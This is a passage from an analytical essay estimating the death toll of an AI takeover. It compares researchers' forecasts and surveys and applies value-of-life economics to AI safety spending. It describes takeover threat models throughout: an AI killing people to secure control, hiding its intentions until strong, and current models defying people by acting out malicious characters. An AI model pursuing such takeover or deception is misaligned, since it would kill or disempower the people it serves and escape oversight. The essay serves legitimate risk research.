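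The 21% can also change for reasons unrelated to the struggle. In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt raised the chance that expansion causes something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. By the same method, the struggle's share falls to 19%. One reader thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AIs would care about humans even a little. If expansion therefore killed everyone in 85% of takeovers, the struggle's share would drop below 4%, even though just as many people might have died in wars and blackouts before expansion killed the rest. The 25% estimate for the struggle itself is therefore a better guide to how deadly Greenblatt expects it to be.

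Greenblatt's 25% is an average, so a typical takeover could kill a much smaller or larger share of humanity. Suppose the struggle kills everyone in 5% of takeovers, 60% of people in another 30%, and 3% of people in the remaining 65%. The average is about 25%, but most takeovers kill 3%, or about 250 million people.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and some of his inputs are open to dispute. He guessed in the comments that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of people. He expected fewer than a billion to die immediately and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. In the climate and crop models described earlier, the largest war leaves 80% of people without food. If one takeover in ten included such a war, raising the war's toll from 20% to 80% would add six percentage points to the average, or about 500 million people.

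### Other estimates near half, and near everyone

Christiano arrived at a similar total in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance that one would happen and kill most humans within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. By these figures, about half of takeovers would kill most people, or slightly more if some did so after the ten years. He has also written that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions, with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

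Another AI researcher replied to Christiano that many people would go on living reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he imagined. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, mostly agrees with Greenblatt. The agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be, because they have read and answered many of the same arguments.

Christiano and Greenblatt also disagree about what would cause the deaths, though their totals are similar. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill more people than the struggle does. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause, and those deaths would count as part of the struggle. If he is right, the struggle could account for most of the deaths.

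Soares and Yudkowsky expect nearly everyone to die. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of their book, argues that the book's thesis is simply that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that people should be more than 90% confident of this. Neither claim includes an estimate of how many people would die in the struggle itself. The struggle kills hundreds of millions of people in the book's story and perhaps nobody in the faster plot on the book's website.

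Different definitions of death explain only a little of the gap between these authors' estimates and Greenblatt's. Soares thinks an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, which he would still call death. Greenblatt does not count copying a person into a computer as death if the person would accept it on reflection. But he says his numbers would hardly change if he counted every copy made without informed consent as a death.

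### A forecast with two peaks

The researcher John Clark Levin thinks highly of Greenblatt's work but disagrees about how the risk is distributed. In 2026 he gave a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. A toll just under 1% would still be about 82 million people, close to the higher estimates for the Second World War.

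Levin adds that if a takeover happens, about 89% of people will die on average. This figure leaves out the 63% chance of no takeover. Extinction or something close to it makes up 78% of the remaining 37%. The middle outcomes make up the other 22%, and if they kill half of humanity on average, they add 11 percentage points.

Leaving out the 63% assumes that no takeover has happened whenever fewer than 1% of people die. It therefore excludes takeovers in which an AI kills almost no one, either while taking control or afterwards. If such takeovers make up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected toll given a takeover falls to 70%. If they make up 30, it falls to 49%, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure, but the chance of a takeover rises from 37% to 67%. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of every possible death toll and still give very different expected tolls for a takeover,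 because they disagree about which futures with few deaths count as takeovers.

| Forecaster | Condition | Chance of extinction or close to it | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A takeover | about 25% | about 50% |
| Christiano | A takeover | no figure | about 50% |
| Levin | A takeover, none of them nearly bloodless | 78% | 89% |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Someone builds superintelligence with modern methods | close to certain | nearly everyone |

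### Would the killing stop partway?

Levin thinks people would fight back while an AI's industry heated the oceans, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks an AI would kill billions and spare the rest only if its preferences were oddly balanced. It would have to care enough about people to disarm them gently, when killing them would probably take fewer resources, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident. If he is right, many deaths that Greenblatt assigns to industrial expansion would happen in the struggle instead.

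The balance may be less delicate than it sounds. In the earlier model of when an AI would kill, a struggling AI spares 30% of humanity only if its weight on human survival is above 0.17, while a dominant AI spares them if its weight is above three in a billion. An AI whose weight fell between those values would kill to win and stop once it was safe, and the upper value is more than 50 million times the lower one. People who resist can also surrender. Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, and historians' estimates of its losses range from less than a fifth to more than half of its population. The winners stopped killing after the war, but an AI that could not watch everyone might worry that the survivors would build a superintelligence, which Paraguay's enemies did not have to fear.

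Levin also argues that complex systems often hold up under strain and then fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they run out of beds, and an army can shield civilians from a massacre until the enemy defeats it. He expects human defences either to stop a hostile superintelligence early or to collapse and leave nothing to prevent total extermination. Rwanda in 1994 partly fits this pattern. The country's Tutsi had no army to protect them, and roughly three-quarters of them died in about a hundred days before a rebel army ended the killing. After a global takeover, there would be no outside army to intervene.

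When nobody is hunting the survivors, however, collapses tend to be partial. The Covid-19 pandemic overwhelmed Peru's hospitals, but the country's deaths did not quite double. In the study of farming without industry, wheat yields fall by 48%. Defences also vary from place to place. In 1918, influenza devastated Samoa but killed nobody in neighbouring American Samoa. An AI would have to break many separate defences at about the same time to cause the sudden global failure that Levin expects, and a weaker AI might not be able to.

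Levin compares the possible death tolls to those of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. Few kill a share such as 35% or 50%, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half of the passengers. He thinks an AI's abilities and intentions would just as rarely combine to kill half of humanity. A superintelligence that kept growing stronger could soon be able to kill everyone many times over. If it reshaped the planet, far more climates would suit its electronics than would suit people.

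Passengers in a crash share one impact, though, while people live in nearly 200 countries with different borders and food supplies. If each country's outcome were separate, some would lose everyone and others nobody, and the world total would usually fall in between. Levin's middle band is also very wide, from 83 million deaths to more than 8 billion. Measured by the share of people killed, it includes the Second World War, the Black Death and, on most estimates, the 1918 influenza. An attacker able to kill everyone would not necessarily do so, either. During the Cold War, countries owned tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and fired none of them at each other.

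Either side could cite the European conquest of the Americas, perhaps the closest precedent for an attack by a technologically superior power. By some estimates, war and imported disease killed 90% of the Indigenous population in little more than a century, but millions survived.

A sceptic in another online discussion likewise found a toll of around a billion suspicious, because it lies in a narrow gap between an accident that kills millions and a disaster that kills almost everyone. The person who had suggested the figure answered with several ways it could happen, including a war with weapons of mass destruction, a massacre that made an AI's control slightly more secure, and extreme environmental damage. The same person guessed, with low confidence, that the tolls of such events follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of about a billion. If one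 standard deviation is a factor of three, about two-thirds of these events would kill between 330 million and 3 billion people. The average would be about 1.7 billion, because a few events with very high tolls raise it well above the median.

Levin also argues that a rogue AI might not weigh what it would gain and lose at all. When current models defy people, he writes, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a psychotic or malicious character. A superintelligence with similar faults might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, for instance after a physics experiment overturned its understanding of the world. Greenblatt's argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humans would not apply in that case.

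But an irrational AI would be more likely to fail. It might attack too early, choose a weapon that did not work or abandon the plan, any of which could kill many people but leave most alive. Greenblatt suggests that the most obvious kinds of irrationality are unlikely because developers select AIs strongly for capability. An AI would need to plan well for months or years to outwit every government, so a delusional one is more likely to cause a deadly failed attempt than to win.

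Levin's two peaks seem more plausible for the final toll than for deaths during the struggle. Once an AI has won, it can do whatever it prefers with the survivors, and it will often prefer the same thing for all of them. During the struggle, its means are limited and some of the defences it faces are much stronger than others. Attackers in that position have usually killed part of a population.

### What larger groups of forecasters expect

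Surveys draw on many more people, but they cover somewhat different events. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters, who worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. They were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the organisers, reports separate forecasts for catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain.

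| Forecasters | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 2% | no figure |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | no figure |

Both groups in the tournament thought a catastrophe was at least four times as likely as extinction. Levin, by contrast, thinks extinction or near-extinction is more than three times as likely as a toll between 1% and 99%. The comparison is rough because the tournament's catastrophes include people using AI as a weapon and accidents in which no AI seeks power. Such events seem more likely than a takeover to stop short of extinction.

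The teams' arguments also help explain the gap between catastrophe and extinction. Some forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them. Others expected people to defend themselves. Forecasters on the other side argued that an AI might need to succeed only once, or that AIs might fight each other for resources and kill people in the process. The remoteness of some villages is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it would not protect people in cities during the struggle.

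All these forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later checked the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the more worried experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

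Faster AI progress makes forecasters more pessimistic. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI in the tournament. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%.

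The newer expert figures in the table are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and date from May and June 2026. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in its slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one. Many respondents argued that faster progress would give society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, since smaller ones would probably lead governments to impose protections first. Smaller disasters would be less useful as warnings if an AI hid its intentions until it was strong.

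None of these surveys estimates the toll of a takeover. The forecasts of catastrophe exclude a takeover that killed 5% of humanity, or more than 400 million people, but could include an engineered disease released by a terrorist with an AI's help. They also do not distinguish a toll of 11% from one of 90%.

Another survey is easy to misread because it set a low threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses or did comparable harm to something like democracy. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance,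 which fell to 9% with pragmatic precautions. These probabilities are much higher than the tournament's forecasts, but they include far less severe outcomes. The tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity was about 800 times as many deaths, and a purely financial disaster did not qualify.

### Why the causes do not simply add up

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the risks are likely to be correlated.

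Forecasts for different causes can also overlap. If an AI tricked two governments into a nuclear war, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI, another under nuclear weapons and a third under both. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the AI experts gave a 12% chance of one from AI alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid. Experts who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

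Adding death tolls from different causes can also overstate the total, because some people killed by one cause would otherwise have died from another. In the earlier example of a continent without power, 350 million people live on a harvest that can feed 184 million if only half of it reaches them, so 166 million starve. Suppose a disease kills 35 million people before the harvest. Adding the two tolls gives 201 million, but many of those killed by the disease would otherwise have starved. The same amount of food still reaches people, so 184 million can still survive and the total remains 166 million.

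The combined toll can also be larger than the sum of the separate tolls. If the disease keeps so many drivers and warehouse workers at home that only 30% of the harvest arrives, that food can feed about 110 million people, and 240 million die. War, blackouts and disease would probably often make each other worse in this way, because they all interrupt deliveries of food and medicine.

The historical figures already contain some of these combinations. Tolls for the Second World War include many people who died of hunger and disease. The ratios of indirect to direct deaths in recent wars include patients who died because a hospital had no electricity. Multiplying battle deaths by such a ratio and then adding the deaths from a blackout would count some victims twice. The 1918 influenza spread among people already weakened by war, so its death rate partly reflects the war.

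The worst cases would also rarely all happen in the same takeover. Calculating an average toll requires describing whole scenarios and weighting each one's toll by its probability. The probabilities and tolls below are invented, but each toll accounts for how the causes might combine.

| Course of the struggle | Chance, given a takeover | Share of humanity killed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
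| Almost no violence | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Conventional war with long power cuts | 25% | 2% | 0.5 points |
| Severe pandemic and failing food deliveries | 20% | 15% | 3 points |
| Large nuclear war and famine | 5% | 60% | 3 points |

The average toll is about 6.5% of the world's population, or some 540 million people, even though half of these takeovers kill almost nobody. The nuclear war adds as much to the average as the pandemic, which is four times as likely. The chance of the nuclear war, or of something equally deadly, would have to rise from 5% to about 38% for the same four outcomes to reach Greenblatt's average of 25%.

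## Does the toll matter for a case that counts only people now alive?

Many people who work on AI safety worry most about future generations. If humans permanently lost control, trillions of people who might have lived well would never do so, even if the takeover killed nobody. A near-term case for AI safety counts only deaths among people now alive, so it can persuade voters and officials who doubt that they owe much to people who may never exist.

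A case that counts only people now alive is easy to make if a takeover would kill everyone. It seems weaker if the AI would let people live once it had won. Collateral deaths could still make it strong, because the struggle might kill hundreds of millions of people. Survivors could also suffer losses as bad as death, which a count of deaths leaves out.

### Putting a price on the risk

The expected number of deaths is

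*E* = *p* × *f* × *N*,

where *p* is the chance of a takeover, *f* is the average share of people it kills, and *N* is the population. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a takeover and it kills 21% of people on average, which is the struggle's part of Greenblatt's estimate. If Americans die at the same rate as everyone else, the expected toll among 340 million of them is about 3.6 million. That is an average over very different outcomes. There is a 95% chance that no takeover happens, and a 5% chance of one that kills about 71 million Americans on average.

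The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures in effect since March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, which would save one life on average.

At that price, preventing 3.6 million expected deaths is worth about $51 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. This overstates what people would really pay, because it comes to about $149,000 for every American, including children, and the studies behind the official figure usually cover much smaller risks. But the total suggests that a risk of this size would justify very large spending.

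The result is very different if both numbers are low. With a 0.1% chance of a takeover that kills 1% of people, the expected toll is 3,400 Americans, about as many as die on US roads in a month. Eliminating the risk would be worth $48 billion.

No policy would remove the whole risk, so the last column of the table shows the value of a policy that removes a tenth of it.

| Chance of a takeover | Average share killed | Expected American deaths | Value of removing all the risk | Value of removing a tenth |
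|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 3.6 million | $51 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| 5% | 1% | 170,000 | $2.4 trillion | $240 billion |
| 0.1% | 21% | 71,000 | $1.0 trillion | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3,400 | $48 billion | $4.8 billion |

A policy that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost only in the first row if it costs $400 billion, and in every row but the last if it costs $10 billion.

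To justify $400 billion at the official price per life, a policy has to save about 28,000 American lives on average. It would have to lower the chance of a takeover by 0.04 percentage points if the toll is 21%, or by 0.83 points if the toll is 1%. If the chance of a takeover starts at 5%, the smaller cut removes less than a hundredth of the risk and the larger one removes about a sixth. If the chance starts at 0.1%, the smaller cut removes about two-fifths of the risk and the larger one is impossible.

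### The tolls that published studies assume

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes a similar calculation with a much higher toll. They consider a set of policies that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters less likely. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, an American's chance of dying in such an event would be at least five in nine.

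They judge that the policies would lower the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. Even with these cautious assumptions, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

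This cautious version would fail with a lower toll. If the catastrophes killed 21% of people, the benefit to Americans would fall from $646 billion to about $247 billion, well below the cost. If they killed 1%, the benefit would be about $12 billion.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The benefit would still be more than seven times the cost with a toll of 21%, but only about a third of the cost with a toll of 1%.

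AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and that part is much easier to justify. Even with the cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a takeover by one in 25,000 and the toll was 21%. If the toll was 1%, the spending would have to lower the chance by about one in 1,200. The near-term case for modest spending can therefore hold even if the toll is fairly low, unless the chance of a takeover is also tiny.

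The study also assumes that an AI catastrophe would be very deadly. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. They define an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which a takeover could do without killing anyone. Yet they count the full 10% towards the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. A takeover that killed 2 billion people would fall below their threshold. They acknowledge that preventing smaller catastrophes would be an extra benefit, but leave it out of the main calculation.

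In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the highest possible toll. He values each life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

In Jones's main example, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in about a third of them.

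A person in this model cares only about their own chance of dying, so a lower toll has the same effect as a lower chance of extinction. A 5% chance of a takeover that kills 21% of people gives each person a 1.05% risk of death, close to Jones's 1%. But a 1% chance of a takeover that kills 10% of people gives each person only a 0.1% risk. Jones finds that at this level it is best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety.

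The 15.8% looks too high, though, because the model seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. If all ten years of spending are counted, even Jones's main example no longer justifies any spending, unless safety is cheaper than he assumes.

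Shulman and Thornley assume that reducing the risk is far cheaper than it is in Jones's example. They assume that $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's national income, lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's example, a whole year's income lowers it by only 0.25 points. The cost of the same reduction in risk therefore differs by a factor of more than 20, which matters as much as the difference between a toll of 21% and one of 1%.

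### Lives that AI could save

Neither study subtracts the lives that advanced AI might save. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does, and it counts only people who already exist. He notes that a superintelligence might cure ageing and the diseases that now kill most people.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

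(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but adds in a note that *x* could instead be the expected share of humanity killed. Because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, he thinks the tolerable chance of launching one could be as high as 100% under the model's assumptions.

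The toll matters more when people can wait for safety to improve. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, one in 40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, one in 1,400. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a launch today would lead to a takeover, and safety work lowers that chance by 10% a year. If a takeover would kill everyone, the best wait is about nine years. If it would kill half of humanity, *p*₀ falls to 25% and the best wait is just under three years. If it would kill 21%, the best course is to launch immediately.

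However, this use of the formula assumes that people who survive a takeover also live for 1,400 years. A misaligned AI might not cure them. If survivors lived only another 40 years on average, the best wait would be about nine years even with a toll of 21%, because survivors would lose nearly as many years of life as those who died. The size of the toll would then hardly affect the decision.

Bostrom's later models allow for people who value distant years less and dislike gambling with their lives. In these models, the best course is often to build a superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position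 abhorrent in present circumstances.

A reader of Bostrom's paper objected to treating a chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the same share of people dying. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for centuries. Most people would find the second option horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, since the survivors could have children.

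One reply was that the model only compares life expectancies and does not determine which risks are acceptable. Killing people chosen at random may also be morally different from allowing a dangerous technology to develop. The formula for expected deaths has the same limitation, because it gives the same result for a 1% chance of extinction and the certain death of 1% of humanity, though many people would judge them very differently.

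### Should the toll change priorities?

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of humanity. Christiano agrees, writing in his reply to Soares that a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptably high, so the exact figure has little effect on how much he cares about AI risk. He also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people survive.

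The formula partly supports them. Raising the toll from 25% to 90% multiplies expected deaths by 3.6, while raising the chance of a takeover from 0.1% to 5% multiplies them by 50. A policy worth ten times its cost at the higher toll is still worth nearly three times its cost at the lower one.

But Greenblatt and Christiano are comparing tolls that are all very high. A fall in the toll from 25% to 1% would cut a policy's benefit by a factor of 25, enough to rule out many expensive policies. Christiano would still be concerned for civilisation if a takeover killed nobody, but the near-term case excludes that concern. Someone who counts only deaths among living people therefore has much more reason than Christiano to study the toll.

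The toll also affects which policies look best. If food reserves and better vaccines halved the average toll from 21% to 10.5%, they would save about 1.8 million Americans on average, as many as halving the chance of a takeover from 5% to 2.5%. For someone who cares mainly about who controls the future, the reserves and vaccines would achieve almost nothing unless they also made a takeover less likely.

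Counting only deaths could favour surrender. Suppose an AI would spare everyone if governments gave in, while resisting it would kill a fifth of humanity and probably fail. A government that cared only about minimising deaths among its people should then give up control. Most advocates of AI safety would reject that conclusion, which suggests that few of them rely on the near-term case alone.

### What to tell the public

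The toll can matter for public claims even if it makes little difference to policy. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the resources of the universe. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter wrote that if this was false, repeating it could mislead people into worrying more about AI, and compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

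The commenter also found the claim suspiciously convenient. Soares had said that he cared far more about the long-term future than about exactly what happened to present people. A prediction of universal death would help him persuade people who did not share that priority, so he had a particular duty to check it.

Soares denied misleading anyone. He said his post was meant to explain only why an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. He admitted that he had not thought deeply about exactly what would happen to people after a takeover, but every future he found plausible for them involved something he would call death. He also doubted that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their families.

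A similar argument came up in a later online discussion. One participant thought the case for preventing a takeover was about as strong whether a takeover had a high chance of killing everyone or a 50% chance of killing billions, but wanted advocates to stop overstating the chance that everyone would die. A defender of Soares and Yudkowsky replied that the two sincerely expected everyone to die, and that if they came to expect survivors, they should change their message even if it became less striking.

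The commenter's point seems right even if Greenblatt and Christiano are also right about policy. A 50% chance of dying and a 99% chance may justify the same treaty, but telling parents that their children will almost certainly die is very different from telling them that the odds are even. Saying that a takeover could kill billions would still give people a strong reason to prevent one, without requiring them to believe that everyone would die.
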